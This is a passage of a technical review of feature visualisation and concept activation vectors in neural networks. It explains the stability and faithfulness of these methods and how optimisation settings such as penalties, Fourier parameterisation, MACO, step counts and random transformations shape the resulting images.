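# Robustness of feature visualisation and concept-direction extraction in neural networks

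## Units, directions and three meanings of robustness

Feature visualisation and concept activation vectors are two techniques for studying what a trained neural network has learned. Both examine the network's internal values rather than only its outputs. Feature visualisation produces an input, usually an image, that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. If the image is full of curved lines, the analyst infers that this part responds to curves. A concept activation vector, or CAV, starts with a concept instead. The analyst collects examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and uses them to compute a direction inside the network that represents stripes. The analyst can then test whether shifting the internal values along that direction raises the network's score for "zebra".

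*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces feature visualisation to the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat, recorded from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired at edges in certain orientations. With an artificial network, researchers don't have to guess which images to show, because a computer can construct an image that strongly activates a unit. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) and used them to look for bias in two standard image classifiers and to compare a model that predicts diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, with a specialist's knowledge. Feature visualisation has been used in debugging and neuroscience, and *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) cites proposals to use it in external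 audits of models. Anyone who relies on these methods to repair, approve or reject a network needs the image or direction to represent the network accurately.

### Inside a layer

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. The first layer takes in the pixels of the image, and the last outputs a score for each possible class. Each unit in a layer produces one of that layer's output numbers, called the unit's activation for that image. Typically, a unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight set during training, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero.

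For example, a layer of two units might take an image of two pixels, left and right, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Unit E outputs the left pixel's brightness minus the right's, or zero if the difference is negative, so it responds to images that are brighter on the left. Unit B outputs the average brightness of the two pixels. For the image (0.8, 0.2), E's activation is 0.6 and B's is 0.5.

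The gradient of a unit with respect to the input gives the rate at which the activation changes as each pixel gets brighter. For E at this image it is (1, −1), so an extra 0.1 on the left pixel raises the activation by 0.1, and an extra 0.1 on the right pixel lowers it by 0.1. For B it is (0.5, 0.5). Training uses gradients to change the weights. Feature visualisation, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, keeps the weights fixed and changes the image instead.

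Most image networks repeat their units across the picture. A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights, a filter, over every position, and all the outputs of one filter together form a channel. When unit E slides along a row of four pixels with brightness 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, it outputs 0, 0.8 and 0, because the only step from bright to dark is in the middle. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes such a layer as a cube of activations, with two axes for the position in the image and a third for the channel. Geirhos and colleagues note that "unit" can mean a single neuron or a whole channel, and Nguyen and colleagues treat "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" as synonyms. Whether a unit is a neuron or a channel, the analyst has a single number to increase, since a neuron has one activation and a channel's activations can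 be averaged over all positions.

The two activations (0.6, 0.5) give a point on a plane with one axis for E and one for B. This plane is the layer's activation space. A third unit would add a third axis, and a layer of 500 units has a 500-dimensional space. A direction is a vector in this space. In any number of dimensions, we calculate how strongly an input excites a direction by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the vector and adding the products. For the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the activations (0.6, 0.5), that gives 0.36 + 0.40 = 0.76. For the direction (1, 0), it gives 0.6, which is the activation of E.

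A unit is a direction that lies along an axis (a basis vector, in linear algebra). *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a direction as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer, with the single neuron as a special case. The other directions matter because single units are often hard to describe. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues found no subtle feature shared by all three, and they call such neurons polysemantic.

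In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong hypothesis that directions are the best representation of all concepts from a weak hypothesis that they are the best representation of some. They regard neither as rigorously proven. The axes, which correspond to single neurons, still matter to some extent. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report in *Feature Visualization* (2017) that random directions in GoogLeNet often seemed interpretable, but less often than single neurons did.

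### From a direction to an input, and back

Feature visualisation takes a direction and returns the input with the highest activation. Finding that input is an optimisation problem called activation maximisation. In the two-pixel case, each step along the gradient of E makes the left pixel brighter and the right one darker, until the image reaches (1, 0), where the activation has its maximum value of 1. That image, white on the left and black on the right, is the feature visualisation of E.

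A CAV is a direction computed from inputs. Suppose the concept is "lit from the left" and the examples are the images (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4). Their average activations are 0.3 for E and 0.5 for B. The analyst also needs comparison images without the concept, here evenly grey ones, (0.5, 0.5), with activations 0 and 0.5. A simple method subtracts the comparison averages from the concept averages, which gives (0.3, 0), a vector along the axis of unit E. If the comparison images are dim instead, say (0.1, 0.1), the subtraction gives (0.3, 0.4), or (0.6, 0.8) once scaled to length one. This direction mixes "brighter on the left" with "brighter overall" because the two sets of images differed in both respects.

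Both techniques work with directions, so the output of one can be the input of the other, and Kim and colleagues optimised images for some of their CAVs as a visual check. The two-pixel image that most activates the mixed direction (0.6, 0.8) is (1, 0), with a value of 1.0, which is the same image that optimising for unit E produced. Yet an all-white image gives 0 for E and 0.8 for the mixed direction. Geirhos and colleagues base their formal definition of an unreliable visualisation method on this kind of situation, in which two units share a visualisation but behave differently.

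### Three things called robustness

Is the picture (1, 0) a robust result? That depends on which of three properties the word stands for.

Transformation robustness is a technique for generating feature visualisations. The program randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each optimisation step, so that the optimisation reinforces only patterns that still activate the target after these changes. *Feature Visualization* recommends it to suppress the high-frequency noise that appears when the image is unconstrained. Computing a CAV involves no corresponding step.

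A result is stable if it changes little when the analysis is repeated with other random seeds, other samples or slightly different settings. To test a picture, the analyst might start again from a new random image. For a CAV, the obvious test is to draw different comparison examples, and *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) studies how the vector depends on that draw. Analysts also have to specify which result they mean. According to *α-TCAV* (2026), a CAV becomes more stable as the samples grow, but a score computed from it need not stabilise in the same way.

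Faithfulness is how well a picture or a direction describes what the network does on the inputs of interest. The term is discussed mainly in work on language, where Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, take it to mean how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation simplifies and will go wrong somewhere, and that an explanation may be faithful for one region of inputs and not for another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight published measures of faithfulness and argues that the word refers to an incompletely specified relation, which leaves room for the measures to disagree. A claim of faithfulness is therefore of little use unless it specifies the inputs and the response. For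 example, "This direction separates striped from plain animals in photographs, at this layer" is much easier to check than "This direction is the network's concept of stripes".

Barez and colleagues likewise list stability and faithfulness as separate dimensions on which to judge a method. Other writers have separated them less clearly, and Jacovi and Goldberg found "robustness" among the many terms used for faithfulness or something close to it. Small invented examples show how a method can have one of these properties and lack another.

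Suppose a unit responds to photographs of rippling water. An analyst optimises an image to excite it, applying random shifts and rotations at every step to remove patterns too fragile to survive a small shift. One run produces a pattern of feathers and the next produces spirals. Both patterns are robust to transformation, since they excite the unit more strongly than any photograph does even when slightly shifted or rotated. But the results are not stable, because the two runs produced different patterns, and they are not faithful, because photographs of feathers or spirals leave the unit at zero.

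The direction (0.6, 0.8) shows that a result can be stable and still mislead. Any search that finds the maximum returns (1, 0) every time, even without random transformations. An analyst who sees the same picture in a hundred runs will conclude that the direction stands for light from the left, but in a collection of evenly lit photographs it registers only brightness. Similar mistakes can happen with real networks. In *Feature Visualization*, a single optimised picture for one GoogLeNet unit suggests the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the program had to produce several different pictures, some had no eyes, and dataset images confirmed that the unit mostly responds to fur texture. One of the images that activated it showed a spoon of about the right colour and texture. Repeating the single-picture search would not necessarily have exposed the mistake. Nguyen and colleagues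 report that optimisation from different random images often converges to similar results, even though a unit can respond to several distinct kinds of thing.

A method can also be faithful without being stable. Imagine two units whose activations are equal on every photograph, both high for stripes and both low otherwise. The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) then give identical readings on all photographs. A procedure that returns a different one of them after each draw of examples is unstable, yet each direction describes equally well where the layer registers stripes. If later layers use only one of the two units, however, the three directions differ in their effect on the output. Some evidence of faithfulness without stability comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active directions in a large learned set. *Unstable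 Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that directions which fail to reappear under a new random seed can still help reconstruct the activations, so they are not just random artefacts, although the stable directions scored higher on an automatic test of interpretability.

Stability is much weaker evidence that an interpretation is faithful than instability is that something is wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes the hopeful view that an interpretation that satisfies robustness should help to uncover faithful explanations. This is partly right, because if two runs give contradictory accounts, at least one is wrong. But a program that ignored the network and always returned the same image would also be perfectly stable.

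Serious methods have come close to that program. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects such failures. In one, saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most for an answer, still looked plausible after researchers had randomised the network's weights. Kim and colleagues recognised a related problem in their own method, since a random set of images also yields a CAV. They therefore repeat the calculation, typically 500 times, and keep only concepts whose scores are consistent and differ significantly from chance. This is a sensible way to filter out meaningless vectors, but it doesn't protect against the dim comparison images of the two-pixel case, which would push the vector towards brightness in all 500 runs.

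Inspecting the image more closely does not show what a unit responds to either. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Optimised images carry the same risk, because random transformations make them clearer, and a clear image is persuasive whether or not the unit responds to what it shows.

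## Optimising an image: objective, parameterisation, starting point and number of steps

The search for the image that most excites unit E could have only one result because the image had only two pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and a great many such images strongly excite the same unit. The image the analyst gets depends on what the program maximises, how it stores the image, where it starts and when it stops.

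### One step of gradient ascent

Write a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives the image x. Activation maximisation, a problem that Erhan, Bengio and others introduced in 2009, is the search for

x* = argmax a(x),

the image x* with the highest activation. No formula gives x* directly. The program therefore starts from some image x₀, usually random noise, and repeats the update that Nguyen and colleagues give in their survey:

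xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

Each new image is the old one plus a small multiple, ε, of the gradient. In the two-pixel case, E has an activation of 0.1 on the starting image (0.5, 0.4). The gradient is (1, −1), so with ε = 0.1 the next image is (0.6, 0.3) and the activation rises to 0.3. Four more steps reach (1, 0), provided the program keeps every brightness between 0 and 1. If the search starts from (0.4, 0.5), however, the image never changes. E outputs zero for that image and for any slightly different one, so the gradient is (0, 0).

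Larger networks can have the same problem. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) visualises the features of a sparse autoencoder whose on-off gate has a gradient of zero. The program replaces the gate with a smooth curve during optimisation, so strictly speaking the pictures show the features of an approximation of the network.

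With many units and layers, a(x) has many peaks. Gradient ascent climbs the one it starts on and ends at a local maximum, an image that no small change improves, even if a better one exists elsewhere. Most programs replace the fixed step size ε with an optimiser such as Adam, which sets a step size for each variable from its recent gradients. They stop when the activation passes a threshold or after a fixed number of steps.

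### What to maximise

*Feature Visualization* distinguishes five objectives. For a single neuron, the optimisation raises one activation at one position. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) points out that the resulting picture doesn't separate the parts that matter from those that barely affect the neuron. It proposes letting the image become transparent, putting random backgrounds behind it and rewarding transparency, so that only the important parts stay opaque. For a channel, the optimisation raises the activation at all positions together, and the picture fills with copies of one pattern. This repetition comes from the objective and doesn't mean that the network responds better to many copies of the pattern than to one.

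A whole layer can also be the target. The DeepDream objective maximises the sum of the layer's squared activations, which exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to but reveals little about any particular unit. The target can also be a group of units, between a single channel and a whole layer in size. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) adds up the activations of the neurons that contributed to a prediction and makes one picture for all of them, though a few very active neurons can dominate such a sum.

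The last two objectives concern the output classes. A classifier computes a score for each class, called the logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by dividing exp(logit) for each class by the sum of exp(logit) over all classes. Suppose a network has only two classes and gives an image a logit of 2 for "zebra" and 1 for "horse", so the probability of "zebra" is 0.73. Raising the zebra logit to 4 increases this probability to 0.95, but so does lowering the horse logit to −1. Maximising the probability can therefore remove signs of a horse without adding anything that looks like a zebra.

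For this reason Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, maximise logits. *Feature Visualization* also reports better-looking pictures from logits, but its explanation is less certain. Optimising through the softmax may be harder, but the researchers tried a standard trick for making it easier and it did not help, which is weak evidence against that explanation.

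Nguyen and colleagues argue for maximising the softmax output instead of the raw score. An image that maximises the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to activate the "impala" output as well, perhaps even more strongly, because the two antelopes look alike, so it fails to show what is distinctive about hartebeests. A real example appears in an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016). When they optimised images for the "grocery store" output, the network ranked "custard apple" or "fig" first for some of them and "grocery store" second.

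Both sides are right, because the two objectives show different things. Maximising a logit shows the features the network uses as evidence for a class, including those that other classes share, while maximising a probability shows what separates the class from its rivals, which may include the absence of some features. The hartebeest problem also applies to hidden units. Analysts normally maximise their raw activations, so the picture for one channel may excite another channel more.

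### Why plain ascent produces noise

If the program only follows the update rule on a trained classifier, the resulting image usually looks like static. In the survey, Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimised for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early image classifier. CaffeNet classifies the image as a bell pepper, although a person sees only coloured noise.

Images can be hard to interpret even when the optimiser succeeds in activating a channel strongly. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) applied feature visualisation to one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, and drove two of the layer's channels to about three times the top of their normal range. Most of the images for the layer's channels were still hard to interpret.

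Some of the noise comes from the way gradients travel back through the network. Many layers shrink the picture by moving their filter two pixels at a time. If the filter is three pixels wide, it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 are covered twice and pixel 4 only once. The gradient for a pixel adds up the contributions from every position that covers it, so alternate pixels tend to receive larger gradients whatever the unit detects. Pooling has a similar effect. Its most common form passes on only the largest value in each small block, so the gradient flows back to only one pixel in the block. *Feature Visualization* shows that every such layer puts a checkerboard pattern into the gradient, which the ascent then adds to the image at each step.

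This explains where the pattern comes from, but not why units respond to it so strongly. *Feature Visualization* links the noise to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a network mislabel them, but its researchers say they don't fully understand the noise. There is some evidence for both causes. Szokalski and Modrzejewski got clear pictures from early layers without their usual measures against noise, as one would expect if each layer adds its own pattern to the gradient. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the noise appears less often in networks that resist adversarial examples.

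Carefully tuning the step size doesn't remove the noise. According to *Feature Visualization*, optimising for many steps tends to bring out some of what the unit really detects, but the noise still dominates the image.

### Penalties on fine detail

One remedy is to subtract a penalty R from the objective, so that the program maximises a(x) − λR(x), where λ sets the weight of the penalty. A common choice is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with brightness 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 has a total variation of 2.4, while the row 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 has 0.8 and is penalised less. An evenly grey row has a total variation of zero, so the penalty also reduces the score of an image with a genuine edge relative to a uniform one.

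Blurring the image a little at every step has much the same effect. *Feature Visualization* shows that this amounts to penalising each component of the image according to its frequency, or how finely it alternates. Blurring removes edges along with noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths areas but preserves edges, works slightly better. These methods do not always remove all of the high-frequency pattern. Some of it remained in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), which combined blurring with random transformations.

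Szokalski and Modrzejewski tested a total variation penalty at weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5. For most of the six channels they examined, 0.5 gave the cleanest image and higher weights smoothed too much. For channel 26, any penalty erased the characteristic fine, feathery texture. They repeated the test on features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer. Most of these looked best with no penalty, and the higher weights produced nearly uniform images. A weight that suits one unit can therefore remove the pattern another unit detects, and readers cannot tell from the smoothed image alone that the pattern is missing.

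Researchers still use these penalties. *SALVE* (2025) combines total variation with a penalty on large pixel values, and *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) also uses total variation. *Resolving superposition* adds a penalty that promotes dark backgrounds. This may suit the images in question, but the resulting dark backgrounds are not evidence that the features respond more strongly to darkness. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues more generally that hand-designed penalties may introduce external biases.

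Penalties can also correct a misleading picture. In Szokalski and Modrzejewski's study, the optimised image for feature 14 first looked like a muddy crowd. When they added a penalty that kept the mean and spread of the optimised values close to those of the generator's usual inputs, the image showed cables instead, as did the dataset images that activated the feature. Both here and in the earlier case, where a penalty destroyed the feathers, it took other evidence about the unit to tell which picture was better.

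### The same optima in different variables

A program can also slow the growth of fine detail without penalising it. *Feature Visualization* does this by changing the parameterisation, the variables in which the program stores the image.

Let unit C respond only to the left of two pixels, with an activation equal to that pixel's brightness. From the grey image (0.5, 0.5), ordinary ascent with a step size of 0.1 reaches (1, 0.5) in five steps. The same image can be stored as a shared brightness m and a contrast d, with left = 2m + d and right = 2m − d. The factor of 2 makes ascent change the shared brightness faster than the contrast. The grey image has m = 0.25 and d = 0, and the gradient with respect to (m, d) is (2, 1). One step of size 0.1 gives m = 0.45 and d = 0.1, which is the image (1, 0.8).

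The left pixel is fully bright in both results, so both searches reached a maximum. Both sets of variables can express every image, and each image produces the same activation whichever set is used. But the second search was faster and ended at an image with less contrast.

This technique is preconditioning. It leaves the optima where they are but changes the direction of steepest ascent. It also changes each optimum's basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points from which the search reaches that optimum. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* illustrates this with the function (z² − 1)², which is lowest at z = 1 and z = −1. Minimising it for two numbers separately, from random starts, gives them the same sign half the time. Their signs match more often if both numbers contain a shared variable, although the function is the same.

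For real images the new variables are Fourier coefficients. These describe an image as a sum of waves, with slow waves for broad areas of light and dark and fast waves for fine detail. Photographs have most of their energy in the slow waves. The program multiplies each coefficient by a weight that is larger for slow waves, which makes them grow faster, as the factor of 2 did for the shared brightness. The weights are essential. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the Fourier representation itself with suppressing noise, but the algorithm they print has no weights, and without them plain gradient ascent takes the same steps as it would in pixels, apart from a constant factor. (With Adam this is no longer exactly true, because Adam treats each variable separately.)

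*Feature Visualization* treats colour in a similar way. The red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together, so the paper measures these correlations in the training images and uses them to construct three uncorrelated colour axes. Images optimised in the new variables seemed much better and developed faster, although the paper warns that a fair comparison is difficult because each version has its own settings.

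They also left open whether preconditioning merely speeds up the ascent, in which case optimising pixels for long enough would give the same picture, or acts as a regulariser and leads to different optima. Ordinary gradient descent seemed to keep improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so it may just have been slow. But preconditioning also seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with every other regulariser switched off. This doesn't settle the question, because an image will contain little fine detail anyway if the ascent uses variables that favour low frequencies and stops early. Preconditioning can also have both effects at once, as it does for unit C.

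Later results suggest that noise is partly delayed rather than suppressed. Fel and colleagues used the Fourier method to make ten pictures for each of 1,000 classes from a vision transformer (ViT), a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On average, these pictures had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. Pictures from older networks such as VGG did not. Szokalski and Modrzejewski filtered high frequencies out of the gradient at every step, but at the faster learning rates they still saw high-frequency artefacts after 1,000 or 2,000 steps that were absent after 100. Neither study directly compares the two hypotheses. A direct comparison would require running both parameterisations from the same starting images until neither improved, then checking whether they produced the same images.

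### Fixing the magnitudes: MACO

If weights only hold back the high frequencies for a while, a stricter method can fix how much of each frequency the image contains. Fel and colleagues do this in MACO, short for magnitude constrained optimisation. Every wave in the Fourier description has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets each magnitude to its average over the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and optimises only the phases. In symbols,

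x = F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ)),

where F⁻¹ converts waves back into pixels, r holds the fixed magnitudes and φ the phases. The researchers chose the phases because people recognise objects mainly by phase.

Unlike preconditioning, MACO's constraint changes the optima, because it rules out most images. For example, MACO can't fill a picture with a fine regular grid, because nearly all the energy would have to be in a few frequencies. The constraint also doesn't guarantee a natural image, although *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations* suggests it does. Natural magnitudes with random phases give something like a picture of clouds.

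Fel and colleagues ran MACO for 256 steps with NAdam, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate of 1.0, and added two kinds of random transformation. They compared it with the Fourier method and with optimisation in pixels on 500 classes. The table gives two of their measures for three networks. The first is the distance, measured inside the network, between a picture and real images of its class. The second is FID, which measures how far the pictures as a group are from real photographs. Lower is better for both.

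| Measure | Network | Pixels | Fourier | MACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from class | FlexiViT | 1,866 | 1,815 | 1,473 |
| Distance from class | ViT | 1,920 | 1,817 | 1,097 |
| Distance from class | ResNetV2 | 1,933 | 1,837 | 1,248 |
| FID | FlexiViT | 247 | 250 | 231 |
| FID | ViT | 269 | 258 | 242 |
| FID | ResNetV2 | 346 | 318 | 313 |

For ResNetV2, six other classifiers recognised the intended class in 82 to 97 per cent of the MACO pictures and 20 to 64 per cent of the Fourier ones. In a test with 174 people, MACO pictures helped participants predict what would excite a class output, while Fourier pictures gave no significant advantage over having no pictures.

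The first two measures give better scores to pictures that resemble photographs, and MACO partly builds in that resemblance. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic picture need not be a good explanation, and that an informative one may have to depart from the natural spectrum and would then score worse. When they removed the transparency mask and the random transformations from MACO on FlexiViT, the logit rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the pictures moved further from the class.

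A second group, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), got much weaker results when they tested both methods as baselines for their own in *VITAL*. They made pictures of the ImageNet classes with three random seeds and fed each one back into the network it came from. ResNet50 assigned the intended class to 29 per cent of its MACO pictures and 21 per cent of its Fourier pictures. Fourier did better on DenseNet121, with 16 per cent against 9 per cent for MACO. Raising the resolution from 224 to 1,024 pixels a side cut the ResNet50 figures to 2 per cent for MACO and 3 per cent for Fourier, even though the researchers found the larger pictures easier to read.

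Görgün and colleagues also examined 90 hidden units in ResNet50, and compared the optimised pictures with the 50 real images that excited each unit most. A score of 0.5 would mean that a picture beat a photograph half the time. The Fourier method scored 0.31 and MACO, which was meant to replace it, scored 0.26, so neither matched the best photographs. The two groups used different networks, software and measures, and Görgün's group had a competing method to promote, so neither set of results refutes the other, but they do show that MACO's advantage is not general.

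### How many steps

The published settings vary enormously:

| Work | What the program optimises | Steps | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* | Pixels | 20 | 0.1 |
| Szokalski and Modrzejewski | Compressed image code of a generator | 100 | 0.05 |
| Fel and colleagues | Fourier phases | 256 | 1.0 |
| *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* | Images, with total variation | 400 | 0.1 or 1.0, by network |
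| Zhu and Cangelosi | Fourier coefficients | 1,000 | not fixed in the algorithm |
| *Resolving superposition* | Fourier coefficients | 2,048 | 40 at the start |
| *Feature Visualization* | Weighted Fourier coefficients | 2,560 | 0.05 |

These step counts are hard to compare, because a step of 0.05 in a Fourier coefficient and a step of 1.0 in a phase change the image by different amounts. Running more steps can also make a picture worse. *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network* (2018) used the software that accompanied *Feature Visualization*, with Adam at the same learning rate of 0.05, and found that after too many steps the pictures looked "blown out" and lost their subtler detail. Units in deeper layers generally needed more steps to reach a similar stage, so a single step count for a whole network will be too low for some units and too high for others.

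Szokalski and Modrzejewski tested combinations of four learning rates, from 0.001 to 0.1, and four step counts, from 100 to 2,000. At a rate of 0.001, the pictures had not formed after 100 or 200 steps. At 0.05 and 0.1, they were finished by step 100, and artefacts appeared in the long runs. One channel gave clear hills and trees at 0.05 after 100 steps and a coherent picture at 0.01 after 1,000, so a lower rate with more steps can produce a similar result. The evidence is useful but limited, since the test covered only two channels and two autoencoder features, and the researchers judged the pictures by eye.

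This is compatible with the continued improvement that *Feature Visualization* reports, because noise also raises the activation, which can therefore keep rising after the picture has passed its best. An analyst who chooses the step count by looking for the clearest picture is applying an unstated penalty to whatever would have appeared next. That may be sensible, but the step count should be the same for every unit in a comparison, or at least follow a rule fixed in advance.

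### Where the search starts

Nguyen and colleagues say that different random starts often lead to similar results, but the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) claims that results depend heavily on the initial image. It adds that people cherry-pick the pictures they show.

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as similar. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* notes that the layout of a picture differs every time, even when the objective is unchanged. An eye may appear on the left in one run and on the right in the next, but the analyst still sees an eye in both. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes six runs that produced similar but not identical pictures even though they used the same seed, starting noise and parameters.

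Starting images with some content have a much larger effect. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues used this effect deliberately. For each class, they grouped about 1,300 training images into ten clusters by their activations in a late layer of the network. They then averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and started one search from each average. The "bell pepper" output gave a single red pepper from one start, yellow peppers from another and green peppers on the plant from a third. For "grocery store", a single output and objective again gave varied pictures, including rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and the front of the shop from the car park. An analyst who used only one of the starting images would have described the unit much more narrowly. The researchers also chose the number of clusters, and a unit may have more or fewer than ten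 facets.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski had to start from a meaningful image, because every search from random noise collapsed into noise. They made their starting images by artificially boosting the target feature while the generator produced a picture. It is therefore unclear how much of the final picture was already in the first one. In one case, at one stage of the generating process, nearly all of it seems to have been, as the results were plain images that resembled the start. While making the starting images, they also noticed a house-like shape for one channel, then found the same shape for unrelated channels with the same random seed. This comparison is easy and worth copying, because a shape that appears whichever unit the analyst targets came from the start.

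Some researchers run several searches and keep the best one. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimises images for a model that predicts activity in regions of the human cortex. It uses five random starts for each region, takes the run with the highest final activation as the main result, and shows the others beside it. Showing the others is important because, for a unit with several facets, the main result alone would hide the rest.

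### Asking for several different pictures

A search can also produce variety without special starting images. *Feature Visualization* optimises several pictures together and adds a diversity term, which rewards them for being different. For each picture, the program calculates how strongly every pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions. The resulting table of numbers, a Gram matrix, describes the textures in the picture without regard to where they are. The diversity term is the negative of the similarity between these tables, added up over all pairs of pictures:

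C = −Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b), summed over all pairs with a ≠ b.

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for tables with the same proportions and 0 for tables with nothing in common. The program maximises C together with the activations, so each picture has to excite the unit in a different way.

The single picture for unit 143 in layer mixed4a of GoogLeNet suggested a dog's head, but the diversity term produced pictures without eyes. The edges in the single picture all curve downwards, like the outline of a skull, whereas one of the diverse pictures also has edges that curve upwards, which fits fur better than a head. For unit 55 in layer mixed4e, the polysemantic neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts, the diversity term widened the description because the extra pictures showed cats, foxes and cars.

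There is no principled answer to how different the term should make the pictures, or by what measure, a question raised in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues. *Feature Visualization* warns that the term can create unrelated artefacts, such as eyes. It can also divide things up unnaturally. For example, the pictures for a unit that responds to balls did not cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls.

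Because of these artefacts, the absence of an object from a diverse picture is better evidence than its presence. If a picture without eyes still activates unit 143 strongly, then eyes are not necessary for a strong response, however the picture was produced. A car in a picture for unit 55 is less conclusive, since the diversity term might have introduced it only because it made that picture differ from the pictures of cats. Before concluding that the unit responds to cars, an analyst has to check how it responds to photographs of cars, and *Feature Visualization* prints dataset images next to the optimised ones for this purpose.

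## Random transformations during optimisation

Transformation robustness can screen out some bad patterns while the program is still making the picture, whereas photographs can reveal a misleading picture only after it is made. *Feature Visualization* reports that even a small amount of transformation robustness seems very effective.

### Maximising an average

With transformation robustness, the program no longer maximises the activation a(x) itself but its average over random transformations τ of the image:

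A(x) = E[a(τ(x))]

Here E stands for the average over all the shifts, rotations and changes of size that the analyst allows. The program doesn't compute this average exactly. At each step t it draws one transformation τₜ, applies it to the image and follows the gradient of the result:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(τₜ(xₜ))/∂xₜ

The gradient passes back through the transformation, so the program updates the original image and discards the transformed copy. One random draw can push the image in an odd direction, but the errors tend to cancel over many small steps because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. The same procedure works when the program stores the image as Fourier coefficients. Zhu and Cangelosi convert the coefficients to pixels at each iteration, then apply the random transformation.

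A high average activation doesn't guarantee that the image produces a high activation under every transformation. A pattern that gives an activation of 10 in nine positions and 0 in a tenth has an average of 9, which is higher than that of a pattern that gives 8 in all ten.

### The 2017 recipe

For most of its images, *Feature Visualization* applied six operations in a fixed order at every step:

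| Operation | Setting | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Pad | 16 pixels on each side | Prevents artefacts at the edges |
| Jitter (shift) | Up to 16 pixels | Moves patterns relative to the network's grid |
| Scale | 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05 | Changes the size and spacing of patterns |
| Rotate | A whole number of degrees from −5 to 5 | Changes their angle |
| Jitter again | Up to 8 pixels | Moves the resized and rotated image once more |
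| Crop | The padding | Removes the added border |

The article explains only the padding, but the roles of the other transformations follow from the geometry. In an image 224 pixels wide, rotating by 5 degrees moves a pixel at the edge by about 10 pixels, and resizing by 5 per cent moves it by about 6. Neither moves the centre pixel, so without jitter, fragile patterns could survive in the middle of the image. Resizing also usually blends neighbouring pixels, which weakens the finest detail.

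There are 55 combinations of scale and angle, so a run of 2,560 steps uses each about 47 times. A run of 100 steps would use most of them only once or twice, and its result would depend more on which combinations happened to be drawn.

The published comparisons of pictures made with and without transformations use a single GoogLeNet channel, number 452 of layer mixed4b, and pictures 64 pixels wide. Without transformations, the channel's picture fills with noise at every stage up to 2,048 steps. With shifts of one pixel, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes of size of up to 10 per cent, the noise largely disappears. However, the code also changes how the image is stored. The noisy run uses plain pixels, while the run with transformations uses the software's default, weighted Fourier coefficients. A further comparison has a separate switch for each technique, and *Feature Visualization*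 reports the best quality with both switched on. This is reasonable evidence that the transformations add something, though it comes from one channel and the researchers judged the pictures by eye.

### What jitter does to a wave

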